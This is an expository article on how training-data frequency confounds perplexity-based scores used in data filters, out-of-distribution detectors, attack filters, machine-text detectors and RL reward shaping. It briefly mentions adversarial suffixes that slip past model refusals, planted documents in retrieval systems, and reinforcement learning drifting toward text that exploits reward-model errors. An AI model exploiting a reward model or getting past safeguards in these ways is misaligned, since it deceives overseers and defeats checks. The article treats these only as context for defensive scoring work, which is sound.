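# Training data frequency as a confound in likelihood-based safety scores

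## What likelihood scores are and what they are used for

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, repeatedly adjusting it to give a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. When a trained model gives a text a very low probability, the text is unusual in some way. Many safety and quality tools therefore turn the probability into a score, which engineers use to decide whether a web page is fit to train on, whether an input is beyond what a system can handle, whether a prompt contains a hidden attack, or whether a student or a machine wrote an essay.

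A text can be unusual for a model without being bad, dangerous or fake. It may come from a website, dialect or branch of science that was rare in the training data. A score meant to measure quality then at least partly measures familiarity, and its errors affect people who write in ways the training data mostly lacked.

### From token probabilities to perplexity

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer splits text into these tokens. At each position, the model uses the preceding tokens to assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary. To score an existing text, practitioners take the probability the model gave to the actual token at each position. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text. Multiplying thousands of small numbers soon gives a result too small for a computer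 to represent accurately, so practitioners add the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

Here is the sentence "Dogs bark at night", with one token per word and invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.05 | −2.996 |
| bark | 0.20 | −1.609 |
| at | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| night | 0.10 | −2.303 |

The logarithms add up to −7.601, which is the **log-likelihood** of the sentence. Reversing the sign and dividing by the four tokens gives the **loss**, 1.900 nats per token (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The exponential of the loss is the **perplexity**, here 6.7. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had to pick among six or seven equally likely tokens. For a single token the negative logarithm goes by the name of **surprisal**, so "night" has a surprisal of 2.303 nats and the loss is simply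 the average surprisal. In symbols, for a text of n tokens:

log-likelihood ℓ = Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁), loss = −ℓ / n, perplexity = exp(−ℓ / n)

For texts of the same length, a higher log-likelihood means a lower loss and a lower perplexity, and all three indicate more predictable text. Log-likelihood is a sum over tokens, so it drops as a text gets longer. Loss and perplexity are based on an average per token, which is why most tools use one of them.

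If the model gives "dusk" a probability of 0.01, replacing "night" with "dusk" raises the loss to 2.476 and the perplexity to 11.9. The new sentence is just as grammatical and sensible, but its last word is less common. One such word has little effect on the average loss of a long document, but using less common words or constructions throughout will raise it.

### Four uses, and the end of the scale that each one penalises

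The third use in this table, flagging text, takes up two rows because its two forms run in opposite directions.

| Use | Property intended | Score | End penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Quality of the document | Perplexity under an existing model | High perplexity |
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Distance from the training data | Perplexity or log-likelihood under the model in use | High perplexity |
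| Flagging anomalous text | Presence of an attack or a planted document | Perplexity of the prompt or document | High perplexity |
| Flagging machine-written text | Authorship | Perplexity under a model that stands in for the suspected author | Low perplexity |
| Shaping rewards | Fluency, closeness to an earlier model, or correctness | Log-likelihood of the response or of a stored answer | Low log-likelihood |

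The simplest use is filtering. Pages collected from the web include spam and garbled text, and *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) describes the representative remedy as computing each text's perplexity and removing the outliers. *LegalOne* (2026), which presents a family of Chinese legal models, reports scoring every document with a small general-purpose model, Qwen-3-4B-base, to get one measure of quality across very mixed sources. Documents with a perplexity above 30 often contained linguistic noise or fitted poorly with the training goal. A single threshold cannot distinguish between these problems, even though noise is a defect of the document itself and poor fit depends on how the document relates to some other body of text. According to the survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), a newer method needs no model because it replaces perplexity with token frequencies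 counted over the corpus, which cuts filtering time more than a thousandfold. The fact that token counts can replace perplexity here hints that perplexity depends heavily on word frequency.

Likelihood scores are used to detect unfamiliar inputs, which the literature calls out-of-distribution inputs, because the scores depend on training data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that if a model is a reasonable picture of its training data, it should give low likelihood to whatever that data represents poorly. The paper checked this on OLMo, a model family with public training data, and found that a statement's perplexity correlated highly with how often its word sequences occurred there. However, how well perplexity detects unfamiliar text varies with the type of text. *AP-OOD* (2026) tested whether perplexity under a small model, Pythia-160M, could separate text like the model's training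 corpus from five outside collections. The paper measured the chance that a random outside text has higher perplexity than a random inside one, where guessing would give 50%. The result was 99% for Twitter posts and 48% for a collection of reports.

Anomaly filters have appeared in official advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2025) told developers to have their applications evaluate the "sentence perplexity" of user prompts to detect adversarial suffixes. These are strings that an attacker appends to a request to get past a model's refusals, and they often look like gibberish. The 2026 version still asks for a check on prompts but no longer names perplexity. Similar filters guard systems that look up documents before answering, where an attacker may have planted a false one. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025)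 starts from the usual reading, in which low perplexity suggests a benign text and high perplexity a poisoned one. It reports that the perplexity of a whole text does not work as a test, and compares the perplexities of a text's parts instead.

Detectors of machine-written text instead treat low perplexity as evidence that a machine wrote the text, because language models tend to produce text that other language models predict easily. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) attributes this to overlap in training data between the model that writes and the model that scores. Researchers also use low perplexity to test whether a text was in a model's training data, and *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) lists this among the standard baselines. The same low score can therefore be taken as a sign of good quality in a data filter, harmlessness in a prompt filter, machine authorship in a plagiarism tool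 and earlier exposure in an audit. It can be good evidence for each of these only if something else distinguishes them.

Because of this reversal, the same confound can harm opposite groups of writers. Writing in a dialect that is scarce in web text tends to get high perplexities, so data filters and anomaly filters will tend to reject it even when it is acceptable. Polished, conventional prose gets low perplexities and passes both filters, but it can look machine-written to a detector. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) finds that detectors using raw perplexity over-flag formal human writing. A correction that shifts everyone's score in the same direction will therefore help in one tool and do harm in another.

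Reward shaping needs a little more machinery. After the first round of training, developers usually improve a model by reinforcement learning: the model produces responses, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this process drifts towards odd text that exploits errors in the reward model. The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from a frozen earlier copy of the model. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) writes the reward for token i of a response y to a prompt x as

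rᵢ = r(x, y) − β ln [ π(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) / π_ref(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) ]

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score, π is the model in training, π_ref is the frozen copy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The frozen copy is a **reference model**, and the logarithm is a **likelihood ratio**, the difference between the log-likelihoods that two models give to the same text. Suppose training has brought two tokens to a probability of 0.2. If the reference model gave the first one 0.1, the penalty is β ln 2, or 0.69β. If it gave the second one 0.01, the penalty is β ln 20, or 3.0β, more than four times as much for the same final probability. The intended property is fluency and diversity, as *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) explains, but the formula contains only what the reference model considered likely. Some newer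 methods put likelihood at the centre of the reward: one design in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) has the model reason about a question and then rewards it with the log-probability it assigns to a stored correct answer.

### Confounds, and the one that tokenizers introduce

A **confound** is a variable that affects a score and also differs between the things being compared, so its effect can be mistaken for a difference in the property of interest. Token count can be a confound in loss per token. Suppose a second model gives "Dogs bark at night" the same probability as the first, but its tokenizer splits the sentence into six tokens instead of four. The log-likelihood is still −7.601, but dividing by six gives a loss of 1.267 and a perplexity of 3.5, so the second model looks almost twice as good even though it predicts the sentence no better.

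Real models show the same effect. Taylor and McCoy ran 18 models on one standard sample of Wikipedia text, which came to 288,768 tokens under Llama 3's tokenizer and 328,704 under Mixtral's. To make the perplexities comparable, they raised each one to the power n_B / n_A, the ratio of the model's own token count to Llama 3's. Mixtral 8x7B's perplexity rose from 4.10 to 4.99, a 21.6% increase and the largest in the set. The adjustment also changed the ranking. Mixtral 8x7B had a lower raw perplexity than Gemma 3 27B (4.74), but after adjustment Gemma's was slightly lower, at 4.90.

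The common repair is **bits per byte**. Bytes are the units in which computers store characters, one for an unaccented English letter and up to four in other scripts. With B for the number of bytes in the text:

bits per byte = −ℓ / (B ln 2)

"Dogs bark at night" is 18 bytes long, including spaces, so both models above score 0.61. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) justifies this measure by pointing out that the byte count is a property of the raw text, so it stays the same whatever the tokenizer.

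That fixes the denominator, but the tokenizer still affects the numerator. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this with untrained models that spread their probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens. Each token then takes log₂ V bits, so bits per byte equals tokens per byte times log₂ V. Enlarging the vocabulary lowers the first factor and raises the second, but the two changes do not cancel. On English web text, the product is smallest at a vocabulary of about 24,000. Two released tokenizers with vocabularies of 200,000 differ by 0.88 bits per byte before any training. The paper also shows how much a confounder can inflate a correlation. Earlier work had recommended a rival measure because it correlated with bits per byte at 0.989, but the correlation fell to 0.057 when Schaeffer and Koyejo removed a confounder.

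Bits per byte also fails across languages, because scripts differ in how many bytes they need for the same content. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) compared small models, each trained on one of ten languages using translations of the same texts, and found that languages that needed more bytes almost always got better scores (rank correlation −0.94). Perplexity correlated about as strongly with the number of tokens. Only the total negative log-likelihood of sentences with the same meaning, not divided by bytes or tokens, avoided this problem.

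Most safety tools apply one model and one tokenizer to many texts, which avoids only some of these problems. A tokenizer tends to split text in an unfamiliar script into smaller pieces, and dividing the total loss by more tokens lowers the loss per token. *Apples to Apples?* describes the extreme case, in which perplexity looks respectable for a language the model has not learned. Loss per token can therefore understate how unfamiliar a text is. Bits per byte is a reasonable safeguard when comparing two varieties of English, but comparing two languages requires matched sentences.

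### Sources, training share and the example of Paloma

Changing the unit of a score does not remove the influence of the training data. A **source** is a group of texts with a common origin or variety, such as a type of website, a dialect, a language or, for protein models, a species. Its **training share** is the fraction of a model's training data that comes from it. If two billion of a model's trillion training tokens come from one web forum, the forum's training share is 0.2%. The **frequency confound** is the part of a score that reflects training share or word frequency rather than the property the score is meant to measure. Whether a score is confounded therefore depends on its purpose. A detector of unfamiliar inputs should respond to a low training share, but a quality filter should not, even if both compute the same score with the same model.

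An average over a large mixed test set hides such effects because abundant sources dominate it. In response, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, divided 16 collections of English text and code into 546 domains, including individual subreddits and programming languages, and reported perplexity for each. They also trained six one-billion-parameter models, each on a different corpus, and kept the other training decisions the same so that differences between the models would come from the data.

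The most extreme result came from a model trained only on C4, a filtered collection of web pages. Its perplexity was 14 on one set of academic papers and 391,171 on another (2.6 and 12.9 nats per token). The second set contains large amounts of LaTeX, the markup scientists use to typeset formulas, and the researchers suspect that C4's cleaning rules had removed nearly all LaTeX. A filter based on this model's scores would have discarded the second set as noise, even though the two sets cover much of the same science.

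Training share does not explain every gap between domains. Short posts from the social network Gab got high perplexities and long threads from the message board 4chan got low ones, which Magnusson and colleagues attribute mostly to length, since a model predicts better when it has more preceding text. Some domains are also harder for every model. The researchers ranked the domains by median perplexity over the six models to estimate this shared difficulty, then looked for models that departed from the ranking. Those that did so most often were trained only on Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages from which C4 also comes.

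## How a source's share of the training data enters the score

Magnusson and colleagues needed six models to separate domains that are hard for any model from domains that were rare in a particular model's training data. Both raise the loss. When a source has a small share of the training data, even a perfect model's loss on each text from that source rises by a fixed amount, which adds less per token as the text gets longer. A real model also has a higher loss at every token because it has learned the rare source less well.

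### The cost of rarity for a perfect model

Take a corpus that mixes several sources, with source i making up a share hᵢ of the texts. Let pᵢ(x) be the probability that a random text from source i is exactly the text x. A random text from the whole corpus is then x with probability

q(x) = Σ hᵢ pᵢ(x)

Training pushes a model towards this distribution. Developers train a model to minimise its average loss over the corpus, and *Why think step by step?* (2023) proves, for two sources, that the share-weighted mixture has the lowest share-weighted loss of all distributions. According to *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025), a sufficiently expressive model ends up close to the mixture. So q describes an ideal model with unlimited capacity and data.

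No term in the sum is negative, so q(x) is at least as large as any single term, hᵢ pᵢ(x). Taking negative logarithms of both gives

−ln q(x) ≤ −ln pᵢ(x) + ln(1/hᵢ)

The left side is the text's total loss under the ideal model. On the right, −ln pᵢ(x) is its loss under a perfect specialist, a model of source i alone. The ideal model's loss is therefore at most ln(1/hᵢ) higher than the specialist's, however long the text is.

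Suppose a source has a share of 0.007%, or seven texts in 100,000. The most that rarity can add is ln(1/0.00007), which is 9.6 nats. Over a text of 20 tokens that comes to 0.48 nats per token, enough to raise the perplexity by 61%. Over 500 tokens it comes to 0.02 nats per token, and the perplexity rises by 2%. The logarithm also softens differences between rare sources: a source ten times as rare adds only another 2.3 nats to the whole text. (The share here is a share of texts. It equals the training share, which counts tokens, when the sources have texts of similar length.)

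The penalty for a small share applies only once because the ideal model adjusts its predictions as the text goes on. *MixMin* (2025) proves that at each position, the weight on a source's predictions is proportional to the source's share times the probability it gives to the text so far. For example, if a rare source gives every token of a text twice the probability that the rest of the corpus gives it, the source's weight relative to the rest doubles with each token.

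| Tokens so far | Weight on the rare source | Total cost of rarity (nats) | Cost per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 7% | 6.86 | 0.69 |
| 14 | 53% | 8.94 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 99% | 9.55 | 0.48 |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 9.57 | 0.02 |

For the first ten tokens, the ideal model predicts almost as if the text came from a common source, and each token adds nearly ln 2 (0.69 nats) of extra loss. After 14 tokens it weights the rare and common sources about equally, and it soon predicts as well as the specialist would. If the rare source differed more from the rest, each early token would add more loss, but the model would shift to the rare source sooner, and the total extra loss would still level off at 9.6 nats.

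Tools that cut documents into blocks and score them separately restart this process for each block. With blocks of 512 tokens, this still adds only 0.02 nats per token to the loss. The effect can matter for a short prompt or a social media post, but it cannot explain why whole articles or long threads from one source get higher losses than those from another.

### What remains in long texts

Over long texts, the expected loss per token on a source has two parts:

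loss on source i = source entropy + excess loss

**Source entropy** is the lowest average loss that any model could reach on the source, which depends on how unpredictable the texts are. Contracts that repeat stock clauses have low entropy and lists of surnames have high entropy, regardless of what a model was trained on. **Excess loss** is the difference between the model's average loss and that minimum. This difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (Shukor, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) splits loss into the same two parts to interpret its formula for the effect of training shares.

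For the ideal model, excess loss is at most ln(1/hᵢ) divided by the number of tokens. A real model has finite capacity and a finite number of examples, so its excess loss also includes the loss from whatever it failed to learn about the source. This per-token contribution does not shrink as the text gets longer, because unfamiliar spellings, idioms or facts can turn up anywhere and a longer text contains more of them.

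Suppose that 500-token texts in a dialect have an average loss of 3.4 nats per token and comparable texts in the standard variety have 3.0. If the dialect makes up 0.007% of the training data, the extra loss an ideal model would have because the dialect is rare accounts for at most 0.02 of the 0.4 difference. The other 0.38 must come from differences in source entropy, in how well the model has learned the two varieties, or both. Only the part caused by the model learning the dialect less well because it is scarce counts as a frequency confound. The size of that part cannot be determined from the two averages alone.

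In real models, a source with a smaller share of the training data can have a lower loss. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* (He, Benhaim and colleagues, 2024) reports on small models trained on 23 languages, grouped into five families. One model with 85 million parameters was trained on the families in proportion to the available text. The rarest family, Indic, had the lowest loss, at 0.99 nats per token, and the most common, Germanic, had the highest, at 3.41. The paper attributes such differences in scale to the tokenizer's uneven coverage of the languages. The researchers therefore divided each loss by the loss of a model trained on that family alone, which reversed the order. The mixed model's loss was 41% above that baseline for Indic and 9% above it for Germanic. The single-family loss is only a stand-in for source entropy, since a small model does not reach the minimum,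 but the reversal shows that comparing raw losses can be misleading.

### Formulas for loss as a function of share

Researchers have measured how loss depends on share mainly because developers want to choose a good training mixture. Most of their formulas extend a standard "scaling law", which gives loss as a function of the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. He and colleagues multiply that law by a power of the share:

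Lᵢ = (Eᵢ + Aᵢ / N^αᵢ + Bᵢ / D^βᵢ) × hᵢ^(−γᵢ)

The bracket is the loss when family i makes up all of the training data, and γᵢ is a fitted constant that sets how quickly the loss rises as the share falls. He and colleagues estimated γ on models with 397 million parameters and shares of 25% to 100%. Putting their constants into the formula gives predictions for the smaller model described above, including two families whose shares were well below that range:

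| Family | Share | γ | Loss relative to single-family model, by formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germanic | 28.1% | 0.068 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Romance | 26.5% | 0.080 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Slavic | 24.5% | 0.094 | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| Sino-Tibetan (Chinese) | 13.0% | 0.109 | 1.25 | 1.24 |
| Indic | 7.9% | 0.131 | 1.39 | 1.41 |

The agreement is close. With these constants, halving a family's share raises its loss by about 5% for Germanic and 10% for Indic.

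Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, chose an exponential instead:

Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ exp(Σ tᵢⱼ hⱼ)

Here cᵢ is the loss that no change of mixture can remove, and tᵢⱼ describes how text from source j affects the loss on source i, with a negative value meaning that it lowers the loss. The original study trained models on 32 mixtures of computer code, books and web pages, fitted the formula to 24 of them and predicted the losses for the other eight. The average error was 0.037 nats for code and under 0.01 for books and web pages. Always guessing the midpoint of the observed losses gave errors of 0.88 for code, 0.13 for books and 0.10 for web pages. *Aioli* (2024) refitted the same formula in six other settings and found that it accounted for 99% of the variation in loss on average.

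Both formulas work well for sources with a substantial share, but they diverge for very rare ones. Under the exponential, reducing a share from 0.01% to zero makes almost no difference to the loss. Under the power law, each tenfold cut in share multiplies the loss by 1.17 for Germanic and 1.35 for Indic, and the loss goes to infinity as the share goes to zero. Ye and colleagues rejected the power law for this reason, noting that real losses stay low even with no training text from a source, for instance at no more than 10 nats. That is too low as a general ceiling, because the C4 model in *Paloma* reached 12.9 nats on papers full of LaTeX. Neither formula was fitted to shares as small as 0.007%. The smallest non-zero share in Ye and colleagues' three-source experiment was 12.5%, and Shukor and colleagues kept every source at 10% or more. Using either formula to estimate how much of a dialect's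 loss is due to rarity would mean extrapolating across three orders of magnitude.

### Why a small share leads to excess loss

Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, offer an explanation of the mechanism. They treat each source as a long list of skills, meaning patterns that a model can learn, with a few very common ones and many rare ones. Sources have the common skills, such as basic grammar, largely in common, and differ mostly in their rare ones. A model with limited capacity learns the skills that reduce its training loss the most. Cutting a source's share makes all its special skills less useful for that purpose, so the model learns fewer of them and the capacity goes to other sources. Even the skills that the model does learn are less accurate if it has seen few examples. This gives

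Lᵢ ≈ cᵢ xᵢ^(−bᵢ) + Aᵢ (D hᵢ)^(−aᵢ) + Eᵢ

where xᵢ measures how far down the source's list the model gets and D hᵢ is the number of training tokens from the source. The constant Eᵢ plays the role of source entropy, and the other two terms are excess loss.

The formula fit data from 64 models well, each with a billion parameters and trained on a different mixture of 17 sources. On mixtures left out of the fitting, its average error was 1.5% of the loss, against 7.0% for the exponential formula. The difference in absolute error was smaller, 0.034 against 0.059, which suggests that the exponential formula was inaccurate mostly where losses were low. Dai and Zheng's derivation uses a simplified linear model, so the good fit supports their account without proving that language models divide their capacity in this way. Their formula also gives an infinite loss for a source with no share of the training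 data, and they left such cases out when fitting it.

Because of the term D hᵢ, the absolute amount of text from a source matters as well as its share. A share of 0.007% is 70 million tokens in a corpus of one trillion tokens, and about a billion in a corpus of 15 trillion. If Dai and Zheng are right, the excess loss of a rare source should shrink as developers use larger models and corpora, even if its share stays the same.

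He and colleagues, however, found the same γ in every model they compared, from 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, so their formula implies that a given share always raises the loss by the same percentage. This cannot hold with unlimited capacity and data, because the mixture argument then leaves almost no excess loss on long texts, while the formula still predicts a gap. The formula is better read as a description of the models they trained.

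Shukor and colleagues provide some evidence on larger models, but it is inconclusive. They compared a formula in which the mixture's effect is independent of scale with one in which it depends on scale. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) notes that the simpler formula assumes mixtures keep the same ranking at every scale. Shukor and colleagues fitted both formulas on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, then used them to predict the losses of a 3-billion-parameter model. Letting the mixture's effect depend on scale cut the prediction error on Wikipedia from 4.5% to 2.1%, but raised it on computer code from 1.2% to 2.5%. A gap measured on a small model therefore may not reliably predict the gap in a large one.

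### Help from related text

A source's own share of the training data can also be a poor measure of how familiar the source is to a model, because models learn about it from other sources. *BiMix* (2024) proposed a formula that uses only the source's own share and the length of training. Shukor and colleagues compared it with their own formula, which includes the shares of all sources. On computer code, the *BiMix* formula had an error of 2.3% and theirs had an error of 0.3%. On Wikipedia, the errors were 0.6% and 0.2%.

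This transfer is easier to see in languages because their family relationships are known. He and his colleagues kept the share of Romance languages fixed and varied the balance between Germanic and Slavic ones, and the Romance loss barely moved. When they instead divided the Indic languages between two groups, more text in one group lowered the loss on the other. They concluded that a family's loss depends essentially on its own share and that transfer happens within families.

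Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyLaw*, found a counterexample. They trained two models that were half Chinese. The rest was 49.5% Spanish and 0.5% Japanese in one model, and the reverse in the other. All three languages belong to different families, yet the model with more Japanese did substantially better on Chinese. Cao and colleagues put this down to the large overlap in vocabulary between Chinese and Japanese. They replace a language's own share in the power law with an effective share:

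Θⱼ = Σ hᵢ φᵢⱼ

The weight φᵢⱼ measures how helpful text in language i is for language j, scaled so that the most helpful language has a weight of 1. Computing the weights exactly would require training a model on every possible subset of the languages, so they are approximated with a method that needs only one training run.

In an invented example, a dialect makes up 0.007% of the training data, and a closely related standard variety makes up 40% and has a weight of 0.8. The dialect's effective share is then about 32%. With γ at 0.068, the formula puts the dialect's loss 8% above its minimum for a model of that size, compared with 92% if the formula used only the dialect's own share.

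The largest study of the question, *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), supports an effective quantity of this kind. It ran 774 training experiments on multilingual data. A formula that counted only text in the target language explained 70% of the variation in loss, and adding all other text with a lower weight raised this to 98%. Loss on new mixtures was harder to predict. Giving separate weights to the languages that most often appeared alongside the target raised the explained share from 66% to 82%. Related text can help a model learn the target language, but it can also compete with that language for capacity. Languages with the same script or from the same family helped each other more, though the average effect of a second language was negative even when the script was shared.

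Longpre and colleagues also give repeated text less weight with each additional pass through it. A developer who raises a rare language's share by repeating the same documents therefore gains less than by reaching that share with new ones.

Even equal amounts of text in the same language can lead to very different scores. Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, trained small English models with the same tokenizer, each on 100 megabytes of text machine-translated into English from one of 24 languages. On ordinary English web pages, the model trained on translations from Swedish had a perplexity of 38, and the one trained on translations from Kinyarwanda had 64, a difference of half a nat per token. A model trained on original English had 29, but it had the advantage of training on pages from the same collection as the test pages. Models trained on text with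 more varied vocabulary tended to have lower perplexity, and the translations from Kinyarwanda had the least varied vocabulary. Models trained on translations from grammatically similar languages also had lower perplexity on each other's training text.

For dialects, these results suggest that the average loss may understate the problem. A model can learn most of what a dialect shares with the standard variety from standard text, but it can learn the dialect's distinctive features only from whatever texts the corpus contains in that dialect or related varieties. A text that uses few of those features may get an ordinary score, while one that uses many gets a much worse score.

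### A score that follows share without a neural model

A source's share of the training data can dominate a score even when no language model is involved. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, by Yeongbin Seo and colleagues, describes a method that replaces perplexity with token counts. The method averages the log corpus frequency of the tokens in each document and treats documents with an unusually high or low average as outliers.

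Seo and colleagues added varying amounts of Chinese Wikipedia text to Dolma, a mainly English corpus. They marked the top 5% and bottom 5% of scores as outliers, so chance alone would put 10% of the Chinese text among them. When the Chinese text amounted to 1% of the English corpus, nearly all of it was an outlier. Above 20%, the share marked as outliers fell to about the 10% expected by chance. Only the quantity of Chinese text changed.

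A token count depends on share much more directly than an ideal model's loss does. If Chinese and English had no tokens in common, a Chinese token's frequency in the mixed corpus would be its frequency within Chinese text multiplied by the Chinese share. The average would then include the logarithm of the share at every token instead of once per text. This lowers the score by 4.6 nats per token with one part Chinese to 100 parts English, and by 1.8 nats with 20 parts to 100. A language model would make much better predictions after a few Chinese characters, but a token count does not use context.

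Part of the drop in outliers probably comes from defining them as the bottom 5% of the corpus. At 20 parts Chinese to 100 parts English, Chinese makes up about 17% of the mixture, so at most 30% of the Chinese documents could fall in that group if documents in both languages were of similar length. The rest of the decline, from 30% to 10%, reflects a change in how the Chinese scores compare with the English ones.

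Seo and colleagues see the dependence on share as useful. They argue that a model cannot learn Chinese from a handful of articles in an English corpus, so the articles are noise to that model even if their content is meaningful. Once there is enough Chinese text, the model can learn from it and the score no longer excludes it, so nobody has to decide in advance which languages to keep.

This is a sensible aim for a developer choosing data for one model on a limited budget, but it is separate from quality, since adding more Chinese articles to a corpus does not improve the writing in any of them. Token counts are also a crude measure of what a model can learn, because they don't account for transfer. Catalan, for example, has little training text, but He and colleagues note that models can learn much of it from Spanish. A filter based on token counts could still reject the Catalan words that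 Spanish lacks, leaving the next model even less Catalan to learn from.

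## Word frequency inside the score and how to subtract it

Unlike Seo and colleagues' token counts, a language model uses context, but a word's overall frequency is still part of its score. The log-probability of a word w after a context c splits exactly into two parts:

ln p(w | c) = ln p(w) + ln [ p(w | c) / p(w) ]

Here p(w) is the word's **unigram probability**, its share of all the words in the corpus. The second term is the **pointwise mutual information** (PMI) between the word and its context, which measures how much more likely the context makes the word. Ehara (2026), in *Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal*, calculates that words in English text have an average surprisal of 7.31 nats under a model that uses only word frequencies, equivalent to a probability of about 1 in 1,500. A word ten times as rare has 2.3 nats more surprisal if its PMI with the context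 is the same.

The sentence "Jackals yelp at dusk" illustrates this, again with invented probabilities and one token per word:

| Token | Unigram probability | Probability in context | Surprisal from frequency alone | Reduction from context (PMI) | Surprisal in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackals | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 13.8 | 2.3 | 11.5 |
| yelp | 0.000001 | 0.002 | 13.8 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| at | 0.005 | 0.2 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
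| dusk | 0.000005 | 0.05 | 12.2 | 9.2 | 3.0 |
| Total | | | 45.1 | 22.8 | 22.3 |

The context halves the total, but the sentence still has a perplexity of 266. Nothing is wrong with the sentence; its perplexity is high mainly because "jackals" and "yelp" are rare words and the context only partly compensates for that.

Context can sometimes compensate completely for a word's rarity. In an article about jackals, the word "jackal" may be as predictable as any common noun. The influence of frequency on a score therefore depends on how well the model uses context, which researchers can measure.

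### How closely surprisal follows frequency

*The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (Momen and Zarrieß, 2026) measures this confound in metaphors. Earlier work found that people tend to rate a metaphor as more novel when a language model gives the metaphorical word a higher surprisal. This could mean that novel metaphors are hard to predict from context, or just that they use rarer words.

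To find out, the researchers took 15,155 metaphorical words from English fiction, news, academic writing and conversation, each with a novelty rating from crowd workers. They computed the surprisal of each word in its sentence under eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and share the same 300 billion training tokens. For the smallest model they repeated this at 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. They also counted how often each word had appeared in the training data up to each checkpoint. The table gives rank correlations, with rarity meaning the negative logarithm of that count:

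| Model and training so far | Surprisal with rarity | Surprisal with novelty | Rarity with novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters, 2 million tokens | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| 70 million parameters, 134 million tokens | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| 70 million parameters, 268 million tokens | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 70 million parameters, 2 billion tokens | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 70 million parameters, 300 billion tokens | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
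| 12 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 |

After less than a thousandth of its training, the small model's surprisal almost entirely reflected word frequency. The correlation between the two then fell and settled near 0.60 as the model learned to use context. The correlation was weaker in larger models, falling from 0.61 to 0.44 across the eight sizes. With frequency estimated from general English instead of the training data, it fell from 0.57 to 0.40.

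Surprisal predicted novelty best at the checkpoint where it tracked frequency most closely, and even there it did slightly worse than frequency. Momen and Zarrieß report only pairwise correlations, but these are enough to estimate what surprisal adds beyond frequency. With training frequency held constant, the correlation between surprisal and novelty is about 0.11 for the smallest fully trained model and 0.05 for the largest.

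The human ratings may also partly reflect word frequency. Raters gave "prying" a high novelty score of 0.59, on a scale from −1 to 1, in a sentence about "the prying eyes of U-Boat captains". "Prying eyes" is a stock phrase, so the raters may have been responding to how uncommon the word "prying" is.

Anyone who chose a scoring model here by its agreement with human labels would have picked the checkpoint whose surprisal was nearly pure word frequency. Small models are also attractive for scoring large amounts of text because they need little compute. The test in *AP-OOD* used Pythia-160M, whose surprisal had a correlation of 0.57 with training frequency in the metaphor study. That figure may be too high for long documents, because the researchers scored each sentence on its own, with little context.

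### The same pattern in reading times

People read less predictable words more slowly, so psychologists test language models by how well their surprisal predicts reading times. Beyond a certain point, larger models and longer training make the predictions worse. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, traced this to rare words. They tested four model families on four collections of reading times and divided the words into fifths by frequency. In all four collections, the disadvantage of larger models was greatest for the rarest fifth. The larger models gave these words such low surprisals that the predicted reading times were too short.

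Training followed a similar course to the one in the metaphor study. All the Pythia models learned to predict frequent tokens first and rare ones later. Their fit to reading times peaked at about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, then declined, most steeply in the larger models. Oh and colleagues cut the preceding text to as little as nine tokens. This raised the surprisal of rare words most in the larger models, which suggests that those models had been using more distant context to predict them. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) notes that the pattern persists in models whose training data excluded the test passages, so memorised passages do not seem to be the cause.

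Oh and colleagues conclude that weaker models do better because large models predict rare words better than people do. Momen and Zarrieß suspect instead that weaker models do well because their surprisal is a proxy for word frequency. This probably doesn't fully explain the reading-time results, because Oh and colleagues had already included word frequency as a separate predictor.

Goodkind and Bicknell (2021), in *Local word statistics affect reading times independently of surprisal*, describe earlier findings that word frequency affects reading even when a word's probability in context stays the same. They report that the frequencies of two- and three-word sequences also have this effect.

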